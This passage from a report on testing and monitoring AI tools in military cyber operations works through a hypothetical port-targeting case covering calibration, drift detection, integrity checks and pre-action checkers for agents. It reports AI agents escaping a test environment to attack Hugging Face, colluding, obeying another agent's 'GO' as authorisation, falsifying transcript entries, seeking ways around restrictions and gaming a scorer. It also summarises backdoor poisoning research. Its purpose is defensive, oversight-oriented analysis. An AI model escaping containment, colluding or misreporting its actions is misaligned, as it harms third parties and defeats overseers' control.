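Suppose the port tool gives 95 percent confidence to 200 labels, of which 90 percent are right, and 80 percent confidence to the other 100, of which 60 percent are right. The ECE is ⅔ × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.20, or 0.10. This result depends on how testers group the labels, and it does not show whether the tool is overconfident or underconfident.

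The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all outputs, without the grouping, where p is the stated probability that an output is correct and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An output with a stated confidence of 90 percent scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

A tool can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help separate correct labels from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the port tool attached "96 percent" to every label and was right 96 percent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help an analyst decide which machines to check first.

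Language models need separate tests because the confidence they state is generated text and may not match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence in their answers and were right 79 percent of the time. The gap was largest on hard tasks. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34 percent confidence but were right about 10 percent of the time. On easy tasks they tended to be underconfident.

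*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence using the Brier score, where lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25 percent confidence. The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on two scores that are equal to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The wide range of scores is more useful to a force choosing a tool.

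None of those questions concerned cyber operations. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave three models 350 real reports on hacking campaigns and asked for details such as the group responsible and the vulnerabilities it used. Precision was 76 percent on these full reports, which averaged about 3,000 words, compared with 83 to 89 percent in earlier studies that used texts of 18 to 106 words. The models were overconfident and could give different answers to the same request.

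*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection and found a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy. For two low-cost models, average stated confidence ranged from 80 to more than 90 percent, although only 5 to 32 percent of the extracted items counted as correct. A flagship model, GPT-6.1-Sol, showed the same pattern. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, since about a fifth of the errors were relevant items missing from the answer key. Invented items were rare, and most errors were real names from the background of a report, such as a vulnerability that another group had used.

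Qian also asked each model the same question five times and counted how often each item came back. This count was much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence and helped rank the more likely items first, but the items still needed checking. In 45 test cases, adding one sentence that misattributed an item changed at least 95 percent of the models' high-confidence judgements. The study is a single-author preprint that used other language models to classify the errors, but this last result matters for any military tool that reads captured documents, because an adversary can write such sentences.

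Agents are no better at judging their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model whether the finished work was correct. The copies predicted success rates of 61 to 77 percent, but the real rates were 22 to 35 percent. Telling the copies to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered confidence in good and bad work alike, and a simple statistical correction did far better. Operating inside an enemy network differs from fixing software, and operators lack the tests that show programmers whether a repair works.

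### Where the truth comes from in a cyber operation

Each of these measures depends on ground truth. In the port, staff could get it from analysts who examine individual machines, from intelligence about the network, or from an assessment of what happened after the attack.

Analyst review can come before the attack, but it is slow. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes two ways to label a new malware sample. An expert can take the code apart, or someone can run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Neither method scales to large numbers of samples. Arp and colleagues add that researchers often rely on services such as VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from antivirus products, and that these labels are not always consistent. An analyst in the port would face a similar problem if the best available evidence was a machine's name and its traffic.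 The tool has already used those clues, so agreement between the analyst and the tool would prove little.

Independent intelligence, such as an intercepted equipment list or a human source in the port authority, is better evidence. But it probably covers only part of the network, and is more likely to cover the parts that already interested intelligence officers. It can also be out of date by the time the tool runs.

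Assessing an attack afterwards cannot prevent errors in that attack, but it can improve the test record for the next one. In physical warfare, an aircraft or satellite can often photograph the damage. Chojnacki and Harrell (2026) of West Point note that NATO and US doctrine treats cyber operations as inherently hard to assess, especially when they cause no visible damage. They add that the effects may take days, weeks or months to appear. Even then, staff have to work out how damage to a piece of technology affects what the adversary can achieve. The UK's National Cyber Force sees this as the main difficulty, according to *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

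The port example shows how such an assessment can be biased towards successes. After the force sends its command, 290 of the 300 machines stop responding. Staff may report a success rate of 97 percent, but this measures whether the command worked, not whether the targets were military, because a civilian computer with burnt-out circuits stops responding just as a naval one does. The attack may also have cut off the force's access to the network, which was its best means of finding out whose machines it destroyed.

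Some evidence will reach the force anyway. If the hospital loses its patient records, journalists may report it within hours, but the force may never hear about a small shipping firm that loses its accounts. The errors that staff learn about are therefore not a random sample, so staff cannot get the error rate by dividing the number of known errors by 300.

Measuring performance also depends on which effects staff look for. Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg of Delft University of Technology propose assessing the intended and unintended effects of a cyber operation as military advantage, collateral damage or military disadvantage. A force that collects evidence only on military advantage will not learn how often its tool mislabels civilian machines.

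Defenders also lack true labels for most of the traffic their tool passes as harmless, because they investigate the alerts it raises and rarely examine the rest. Developers sometimes use the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. *ADAPT* (2025) does this to keep a malware detector up to date while the real labels are delayed. These provisional labels may help in training, but they cannot be used to test the tool, because a tool scored against its own predictions would always get 100 percent.

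*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) uses "blind period" to mean the time between making a decision and learning its true outcome. The paper studies bank fraud, where customers usually report a false charge within days or weeks. In a military cyber operation, the blind period may never end, because the force may never hear from the owner of a machine it destroyed.

### Estimating performance without the truth

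Statisticians have developed methods to estimate a model's performance from old test results and new, unchecked data. These would be attractive for a dashboard because they need no analysts and can update continuously. But they all assume that certain things have stayed the same since the tests. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method works for every kind of change.

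At the port, for example, the tool flagged 300 of 2,000 machines. Staff might assume that flags are as reliable there as they were in the tests, where 96 percent were right. That assumption, a simple form of what statisticians call covariate shift, implies that 12 of the 300 machines are civilian.

Staff might instead assume that only the proportion of military machines differs, which is known as label shift. If the tool still finds 95 percent of military machines and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones, the number of military machines M follows from:

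0.95 × M + 0.02 × (2,000 − M) = 300

This gives about 280 military machines, of which the tool flagged 266. The other 34 flagged machines are civilian. Both assumptions fit the test record, because these two rates produce 96 percent precision on a network that is one-third military. The 300 flags alone are not enough to tell whether 12 or 34 of the flagged machines are civilian.

The second estimate is also sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 4 percent in the port, the same equation would give about 70 civilian machines. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to calculate a confidence interval under label shift. The interval shows the uncertainty that a single number leaves out, but it is valid only if the label-shift assumption holds.

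Other methods use more information than the number of flags.

| Method | How it works | What must hold in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Give more weight to test machines that resemble those in the port | A machine with given features is as likely to be military as before, and the tests covered every kind of machine |
| Average confidence | Average the tool's confidence over the 300 flags | The confidence is calibrated on this network |
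| Confidence threshold | Find the cut-off at which the share of test labels below it equals the test error rate, then count the port's labels below it | The same cut-off works on this network |
| Disagreement | Count how often two separately trained models give different labels | The models do not make the same mistakes |

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on classifiers that screen for unsafe content, proves that average confidence over the flagged items equals precision if the scores are calibrated to current traffic. An average confidence of 88 percent would then imply 264 correct labels in the port. But staff would need checked answers from the port to know whether the scores are calibrated there.

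Garg and colleagues introduced the threshold method and compared it with the others on images and text. When the new data were distorted or came from a different source, its estimates were usually within 6 percentage points of the true accuracy. When the data contained kinds of object absent from training, even its best version was off by about 7 to 18 points on average, while average confidence was off by 22 to 30 points. Disagreement between models worked reasonably well on several image collections but was off by 24 points on handwritten digits.

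Those results do not include cyber tools, and the closest military evidence comes from radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) proposes an estimator that compares a detector's outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and they held up better than estimates based on average confidence as conditions changed. A 10-point error may be acceptable for a radar engineer, but on a list of 300 targets it amounts to 30 machines. The method would presumably also be less accurate if the port's mix of classes really did differ from the training data.

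Researchers have tried to fix these weaknesses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident and rare classes make this worse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second, more general model, because a model's own biases grow when the data change. Both groups report better estimates, but their methods still depend on an assumption.

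A more cautious approach is to stop estimating performance where the tool has no relevant test record. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) sets aside inputs that lie far from the training data and counts them as errors. In the port, this would mean treating the 60 machines with crane-control software as civilian until an analyst checks them, and applying the estimate only to the other 240. This is pessimistic, but it prevents confident labels on unfamiliar machines from improving the average.

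Checking for unfamiliar inputs would not help if the adversary had disguised its naval computers as a shipping firm's and the firm's as naval ones, because every machine could still look familiar. Fraudsters do something similar when they make false charges resemble normal ones. Solozobov warns that when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, performance estimates based on a tool's confidence are typically too high. These estimates are therefore least reliable when an enemy is trying to mislead the tool.

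Even a modest number of checks is worth adding to such an estimate, though it may not settle the matter. The four errors the analysts found in 50 labels are compatible with either 12 or 34 civilian machines on the list. To distinguish these reliably, they might have to check about 200 labels, where they would expect eight errors in the first case and 23 in the second. That is two-thirds of the target list, so the commander could reasonably ask them to check the rest.

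## Detecting changes in data, models and results

When analysts check a sample of the port tool's labels, they learn how well it works that day. If the force keeps using the tool for weeks, the port's owners will install new software and the navy will move work between machines, so the result will become less and less informative. Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes the baseline less informative. A dashboard can flag such changes with a deviation alert, a warning that a monitored quantity has left its expected range. Staff then have to work out what has changed and whether it matters.

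### What can change

Inputs can change while the correct answers stay the same. If the port authority replaces an old operating system, its computers no longer resemble those in the tests, but they are still civilian. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their Australian, New Zealand and British partners, gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

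The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change. If the navy moves its supply planning onto a shipping firm's computers, those machines may become military objectives even though their software, names and traffic look the same. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) calls this "concept drift", following an older definition by Gama and colleagues. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any change over time in the statistical properties of the data. An engineer who reports "no concept drift" may therefore have checked only the inputs.

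Finally, someone may tamper with the model, its training data or its live feeds.

| What changes | Example in the port | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The port authority installs a new operating system | A comparison of today's machines with those in the tests |
| Relation between inputs and correct labels | The navy starts using a shipping firm's computers | Analysts' checks of individual labels |
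| Model or data, through tampering | An intruder replaces the model file or edits a data feed | Hashes, signatures and records of where the data came from |

If the navy disguises its computers as civilian ones, only the relation between inputs and correct labels changes, and the tool's files all stay intact.

### Comparing today's inputs with the test record

Staff can compare inputs without knowing any correct labels. Berruz Chungata and colleagues describe a standard two-sample test for this, based on a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For the port, staff would take one sample of machines from the tests and another from the port, and describe each machine by a list of numbers, such as its traffic volume and the age of its software. The similarity of two machines x and y is:

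k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists, and σ sets the scale, using the median distance between pairs of machines. Identical machines have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The software then averages these similarities:

MMD² = average within the test sample + average within the port sample − 2 × average between the samples

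If the port machines resemble the test machines, the average similarity between the two samples is about the same as the average within each, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the test sample, 0.55 within the port sample and 0.40 between them. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.55 − (2 × 0.40), or 0.35.

The software checks whether 0.35 is unusually large by mixing the two samples, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the figure, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of 1,000 random splits give 0.35 or more, the p-value is about 0.008, and a force that set its limit at 0.01 would raise an alert. A p-value above the limit would not prove that the port matches the tests, because a comparison of small samples can easily miss a real difference.

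*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) uses two alternatives, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and a domain classifier. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares one feature at a time and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A domain classifier is a model trained to tell old samples from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the two sets are probably similar.

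All of these methods judge a whole batch. An out-of-distribution score judges each item separately, so it could pick out the 60 machines that run crane-control software. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, built a detector of this kind for a task close to the port tool's, identifying types of household device from their network traffic. For each type of device c and each traffic feature f, they estimated from the training data how common each value is. They then set a threshold θ so that no more than 1 percent of normal values would be rarer than the threshold. Once the classifier has assigned a connection to type c, the detector flags it if:

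p(x) < θ for at least one feature f

where p(x) is the estimated frequency of the observed value for that type and feature. One odd feature is enough. When the classifier mistook a Sony speaker for an Apple HomePod, for instance, only the variation in packet timing was out of range. But the detector examines 22 features. If they were independent, it could flag up to 1 − 0.99²², or about 20 percent, of perfectly normal connections.

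Scores for individual items can also help monitor whole batches. Berruz Chungata and colleagues train a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training data, and then track the ratio of items outside the boundary to items inside it. If this ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.20 in the port, staff would know that unfamiliar machines had become more common, but not whether the tool was labelling them wrongly.

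### Adding up the checked results

Staff can detect a rise in errors more directly with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up the evidence from each label as analysts check it. Suppose the force uses the tool continuously on a network where 2 percent of its military flags are normally wrong, and wants to know quickly if that share rises to 10 percent. Each day the tool flags 120 machines, and analysts check 12 chosen at random.

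A wrong flag is five times as likely if the error rate is 10 percent as it is at 2 percent, so it adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, to the sum. A correct flag is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085. The sum never falls below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score of the latest check)

The alert sounds when the sum reaches 3. If the sum starts at zero, the first wrong flag analysts find raises it to 1.61. Ten correct flags lower it to 0.76, and a second wrong flag raises it to 2.37. Four more correct flags lower it to 2.03, and a third wrong flag raises it to 3.64, which triggers the alert. Staff can look up when the sum was last at zero, which is a reasonable estimate of when the change began.

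At an error rate of 2 percent, the average check lowers the sum by about 0.05, so it keeps returning to zero. At 10 percent, the average check adds:

0.10 × 1.61 − 0.90 × 0.085 ≈ 0.084

Dividing 3 by 0.084 gives about 36 checked flags before the alert. A fuller calculation that allows for the size of the jumps and the floor at zero gives an average of about 31 flags. Individual delays vary widely.

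At 12 checks a day, analysts take three days to complete 36 checks. In that time the tool flags 360 machines, of which about 36 are civilian, compared with about seven at the normal rate. The analysts find only about four of these civilian machines, so if the force attacks flagged machines on the same day, it may hit more than 30 civilian computers before the alert sounds. If each check takes a week to produce an answer, the tool will wrongly flag another 84 machines in the meantime. If the operation can wait, the force could avoid this harm by holding back each day's targets until the checks are complete.

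With a threshold of 1.5, a single wrong flag would set off the alert. The average delay at a 10 percent error rate would fall to 10 checks, or less than a day. But when nothing was wrong, staff would get a false alarm about once every 50 checks, or every four days. At a threshold of 3, they would get one about every 570 checks, or roughly every seven weeks.

The chart also takes much longer to reveal a smaller change, so a moderate rise in the error rate can do more damage before the alert than a large one. If the error rate rises only to 5 percent, the fuller calculation gives an average delay of about 93 checks. By then the tool has wrongly flagged about 47 machines, compared with 31 by the time of the alert at a 10 percent error rate.

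False alarms add up when a dashboard has many monitors. If each of 20 independent monitors has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any hour, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Over an eight-hour watch it is about 80 percent, and staff who get frequent false alarms may start to ignore real alarms. Engineers could lower the hourly chance for the whole dashboard to 1 percent by setting each monitor's chance to about 0.05 percent, but this would make every monitor slower to detect real changes. Monitors often share data, so they are not independent. One harmless software update could set off five of them together, and an officer might mistake this for five separate pieces of evidence.

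### How quickly security tools go out of date

For years, many researchers tested malware detectors on a random part of the same collection they had used for training. A detector could then learn from programs newer than those in its test, which it could never do in service. In 2019 Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules to prevent this in a framework called TESSERACT. As *DRMD* restates them, every training sample must be older than every test sample, and the samples in each test must come from the same period. (The third rule, a realistic share of malware, came up earlier.) They also introduced a score called Area Under Time, which averages performance over N successive periods:

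AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (performance in one period + performance in the next) / 2

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three periods has an AUT of 0.775. The AUT is a fairer summary than the first score alone, but a commander who uses the tool in the third period is relying on a detector that scores 0.6.

These rules only help if the data cover enough time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that data collected at a single moment cannot show drift, however researchers divide them. Results also depend on where the dividing date falls, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". Across different dates, the Android malware detector Drebin had an average AUT of 0.72 and a related detector, DeepDrebin, averaged 0.70. DeepDrebin's results varied considerably more, so a test with only one dividing date could have made either tool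 look better, depending on the date.

The largest declines in detector performance in recent studies come from Android malware. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. The researchers trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, did not update them, and measured their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The LightGBM detector's F1 score was 97.5 percent on unseen apps from the training years, 59.5 percent on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 percent on apps from 2018 onwards.

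Almost all of this decline came from missed malware. The share of malware that LightGBM missed rose from less than 2 percent to 51 percent and then 64 percent, while the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

Few organisations would leave a detector without updates for a decade. The decline was also uneven, with better scores in 2019–2022 than in 2018. On another Android collection, which ends in 2018, LightGBM's score fell only from 86 to about 67 percent. Windows malware can change more slowly still. *AsmRAG* (2026) ordered test files by the date they first appeared, and the F1 score of an existing detector, EMBER, fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

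Tools that analyse network traffic can degrade faster. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested classifiers that guess which website someone is visiting through the anonymity network Tor. Over six months, the F1 scores of three classifiers fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.55–0.69. A fourth held up better over time but was less robust when the researchers moved it to a different network. A force therefore cannot assume that a tool that works well on several networks will keep working for several months.

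Azizi and colleagues followed 21 types of household device in a laboratory for more than two years. They trained a classifier on traffic from the last three months of 2021, when its F1 score was 0.974, and left it unchanged. Performance began to fall in mid-2022. It partly recovered in late 2023 because some devices returned to behaviour the classifier could recognise. The classifier continued to identify six types reliably, got worse at 11, and got worse then improved at four. The port tool might likewise become unreliable for office computers while still labelling servers correctly, so the display should show error rates by type of machine where there are enough checks to calculate them.

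None of these studies involved a military tool, so their numbers do not show how long one would stay reliable. In wartime, an adversary that suspects such a tool is being used against it has strong reasons to change its network quickly.

### When an alert and the error rate disagree

An input alert shows that conditions differ from those in the tests, but the tool may still work well. During the first week of Azizi and colleagues' trial, traffic from a Philips smart-lighting hub covered only part of the range in the training data. A test comparing the two distributions would have detected a difference, even though the classifier identified nearly all of the hub's traffic correctly.

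Azizi and colleagues designed their own detector to avoid this problem, with limited success. It caught 77 percent of misidentified connections on average, but it also flagged 29 percent of correctly identified ones in the first six months and a larger share later. If 5 percent of all connections were misidentified, only about one in eight flagged connections would be a real error.

Kalný and colleagues used six families of Windows malware to look for measures of drift that predict a loss of accuracy in the next period. Their most reliable method used two-month periods and tracked changes in the features the classifier relied on. It was the only method for which more drift went with a greater loss of accuracy in every pair of families.

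Input alerts can still be useful for deciding when to retrain a model. Berruz Chungata and colleagues ran 400 experiments with four types of malware classifier. They left some classifiers unchanged, retrained others at regular intervals, and retrained the rest only after one of three drift detectors raised an alert. Retraining after alerts was about as accurate as regular retraining and required fewer new models.

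However, a new model is not necessarily better than the old one. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) studied when to replace the model in a network intrusion detector. Better monitoring of the inputs did not lead to better decisions about replacement, because it does not measure the model's errors. The amount of training data mattered more. With 2,000 examples per class instead of 512, the benefit of switching to the new model grew by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks and the share of harmless traffic classified correctly. But always installing the new model caused no net harm in 13 replays of real traffic in its original order.

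For the port tool, retraining would also mean using a model that testers had not examined. Checking more labels would be a better immediate response to an input alert. Azizi and colleagues found that a drift detector is good for deciding how many items to label but bad for choosing which ones, because the items it flags represent only part of what has changed. Analysts should therefore choose the extra items at random.

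A lack of alerts can be just as misleading. When the navy moves onto the shipping firm's computers, the inputs may hardly change, so a two-sample test has little to detect. Changes in rare events are also easy to miss. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) cites a review that lists the imbalance between attacks and normal traffic as one reason drift is hard to find in intrusion detection. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, intruders could replace every technique they use and alter only 0.1 percent of the inputs.

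A monitor can also stop raising alarms because it is no longer receiving data. If analysts are too busy to check any flags, the cumulative sum does not change, and the flat line on the screen looks reassuring. The display should therefore show the time of the last check and the number of checks that day.

### What integrity checks can establish

Detecting tampering requires different evidence, such as a hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a file. Even a tiny alteration almost certainly produces a different code. If the model's hash matches the one that testers recorded, the force is running the same file that they tested. The force must store the recorded hash separately from the model, or an intruder could replace both.

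The developer digitally signs each update with a secret key, and the tool refuses any update whose signature does not match. A matching signature shows that someone with the key approved that exact version and that nobody has altered it since. It does not protect against a dishonest developer or someone who has stolen the key.

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, and that whoever makes a revision sign it. If staff discover that a port directory is false, they can use such a log to find every label that depended on it. But the log cannot show that the directory was accurate when the force obtained it.

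These limits matter because an attacker may need to corrupt very little of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included some corrupted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number was nearly the same for every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

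The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests could miss the poisoning. A poisoned tool in service could have a matching hash, familiar inputs and a low measured error rate until an adversary used the trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, and how far the result extends to larger models or to cyber tools is uncertain.

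The finding also casts doubt on the agencies' recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Further training on clean data did weaken one type of backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had introduced it.

The agencies also offer a rule of thumb that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest tampering. This may help staff decide what to investigate first, but the speed of a change is weak evidence in a war. The port authority could update every computer overnight for innocent reasons, and an adversary could alter a data feed a little each day.

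### What a complete alert specifies

The specimen display for the port had one open alert, which reported that unfamiliar software had become more common since yesterday. A commander who reads this cannot tell which test result is now in doubt, how large the increase is, or what anyone should do about it. The force needs to settle these points before the operation, when nobody is under pressure to explain the alert away. For the cumulative-sum chart, the rule could be:

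| Part of the rule | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption watched | About 2 percent of the tool's military flags on this network are wrong |
| Signal and update rate | Cumulative sum of randomly chosen flags that analysts check; 12 checks a day |
| Threshold | 3, with a false alarm about every 570 checks |
| Response and deadline | Within 15 minutes, stop attacks that rely on the tool's flags; within two days, check 50 more flags from the period since the sum was last at zero |
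| Responsible person | The watch officer stops the attacks; the unit's engineer leads the investigation; the commander decides whether to resume |

An alert matters to the commander's decision when it calls into question an assumption behind that decision. If the force approved the operation assuming that 2 percent of flags would be wrong, a rise to 10 percent undermines the estimate of civilian harm. An alert about the age of the model file might not affect that estimate.

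The deadline should depend on how quickly the tool can cause harm. Two days may be acceptable for an investigation once attacks have stopped, but not while they continue. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that monitoring gives little protection if it reveals a problem too late or operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Monitoring a cyber tool likewise gives little protection if a watch officer has to wake a general before stopping it, especially if the tool is an agent that may exceed its task within minutes.

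The engineer needs more than the alert to find the cause. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record an agent's model calls, retrieved data and tool outputs so that staff can rerun a case under controlled conditions. If the port tool keeps such records, the engineer can feed last week's inputs to today's model. If the labels differ from last week's, the model or its settings have probably changed; otherwise, the cause is more likely to lie in the network, the data feeds or the analysts' own checks.

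## Monitoring what cyber agents do and how far effects spread

An engineer can replay a case only if someone recorded its steps. This is simple for the port tool, because each output is a label that an analyst can check separately. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to produce one result, and the result can be right even if some of the steps were harmful.

Suppose the force tells an agent to shut down the navy's supply system in the port. The agent does so and correctly reports that the system is down, but along the way it also copies passwords from a shipping firm's server and changes a setting on the hospital's firewall. A monitor that checked only the final report would record a success. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the trajectory as the unit of behaviour.

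Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has a 99 percent chance of staying within the task, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps in a run do is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. In practice, one step outside the task can make another more likely.

### What the record has to contain

| Record | Entry for the port agent | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
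| Task and authority | Shut down the naval supply system; approved by the commander for 02:00 to 05:00 | Whether the agent is still working on an approved task |
| Systems contacted | Each address, the machine behind it and the time | Whether the agent reached civilian machines |
| Tools called | Each command, with its inputs and results | How the agent got from one step to the next |
| Changes made | Each file or setting before and after | What to restore, and what harm to expect |
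| Agents delegated to | Each helper, its task and its permissions | How many agents a stop order must reach |

The most detailed public evidence on such records comes from a company's test, not a military operation. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board the agents had improvised. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

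The transcripts had start and end times but not times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. If an agent changed the hospital's firewall at about the time staff ordered it to stop, a commander would need a timestamp on each action to tell which came first.

Commanders can just as easily lose track of who authorised an action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover another company's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A military record should therefore trace every permission back to a human order. It should also trace assignments, because when METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single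 coordinating agent.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A force could run a similar test by comparing the agent's own record with an independent log of network traffic. A connection that appears only in the traffic log would suggest that the agent's record is incomplete. The log needs to be independent because agents can falsify their own records. METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries made by agents, though all the cases it found were small experiments.

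No human could read all this material in time, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had sometimes been deceptive. A dashboard that uses a language model to summarise trajectories is open to the same problems, so each line of the summary should link to the raw record.

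### Checking an action before the agent carries it out

A record helps staff only after an action, whereas a checker between the agent and its tools can prevent one. For the port agent, its rule might be:

allow the action only if the target is on the approved list, *and* the time is within the approved window, *and* the effect is on the permitted list, *and* the total number of machines affected stays within the limit

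At 02:10 the agent proposes to shut down 12 naval servers. All 12 are on the list, the window runs from 02:00 to 05:00, and the commander has approved shutdowns. The agent has already shut down 280 machines, and 12 more would bring the total to 292, under the limit of 300, so the checker allows the action and records it. At 02:14 the agent proposes to shut down ten more. The checker blocks this because the total would reach 302, and alerts the watch officer.

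The limit has to cover all the agents together, or ten helpers with a limit of 300 each could shut down 3,000 machines. A helper should never receive wider permissions than the agent that delegated to it. The checker has to confirm which machine is behind an address just before the action, not when the agent made its plan.

Effects are harder to check than targets and times. They are roughly predictable if the agent can choose only from a short menu of commands that testers have tried, but if it writes its own code, the checker may have to rely on the agent's description of that code. The approved target list can also be wrong. If it consists of the 300 machines the port tool labeled military, even a checker that works perfectly will allow attacks on every civilian machine among them.

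Software enforcement suits clear prohibitions, such as a list of off-limits hospital addresses, because it works even when nobody is watching. Warnings are better for questions that need judgement, such as whether the expected civilian harm has become excessive, but they work only if someone sees, understands and acts on them. OpenAI offers its customers a mixture of the two, in which a second model reviews certain actions in advance and either blocks them or asks the user. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiment on an attack it already understood.

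An instruction to an agent is a weaker safeguard than a software block or a warning to a person. METR reported that agents told to use only one specified weakness to solve each task discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. A commander who sees "civilian networks excluded" on a display needs to know whether software blocks access to those networks, a person gets a warning, or someone has only told the agent to stay away.

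### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is a movement away from the task that the agent's operator set. A scope check can miss it, because an agent may pursue the wrong goal using only permitted actions. One simple measure would be:

drift = 1 − (steps that serve the assigned task / all steps in the period)

If 95 of every 100 steps served the task in tests but only 70 of the port agent's last 100 did, drift has risen from 0.05 to 0.30. Judging whether a step serves the task is hard. Examining a printer, for example, may look irrelevant until it turns out that the printer stores the navy's delivery notes.

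METR did something similar after the Hugging Face incident by sorting the agents' messages by purpose. In the first hours, most were about finding valid solutions to the test. By 10 July, most were about deceiving the software that scored it, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60 percent related to the attack. Anyone tracking these shares live could have seen the goal change. But METR chose its categories after the event, and its classifier separated two kinds of cheating so poorly that the investigators merged them into one category.

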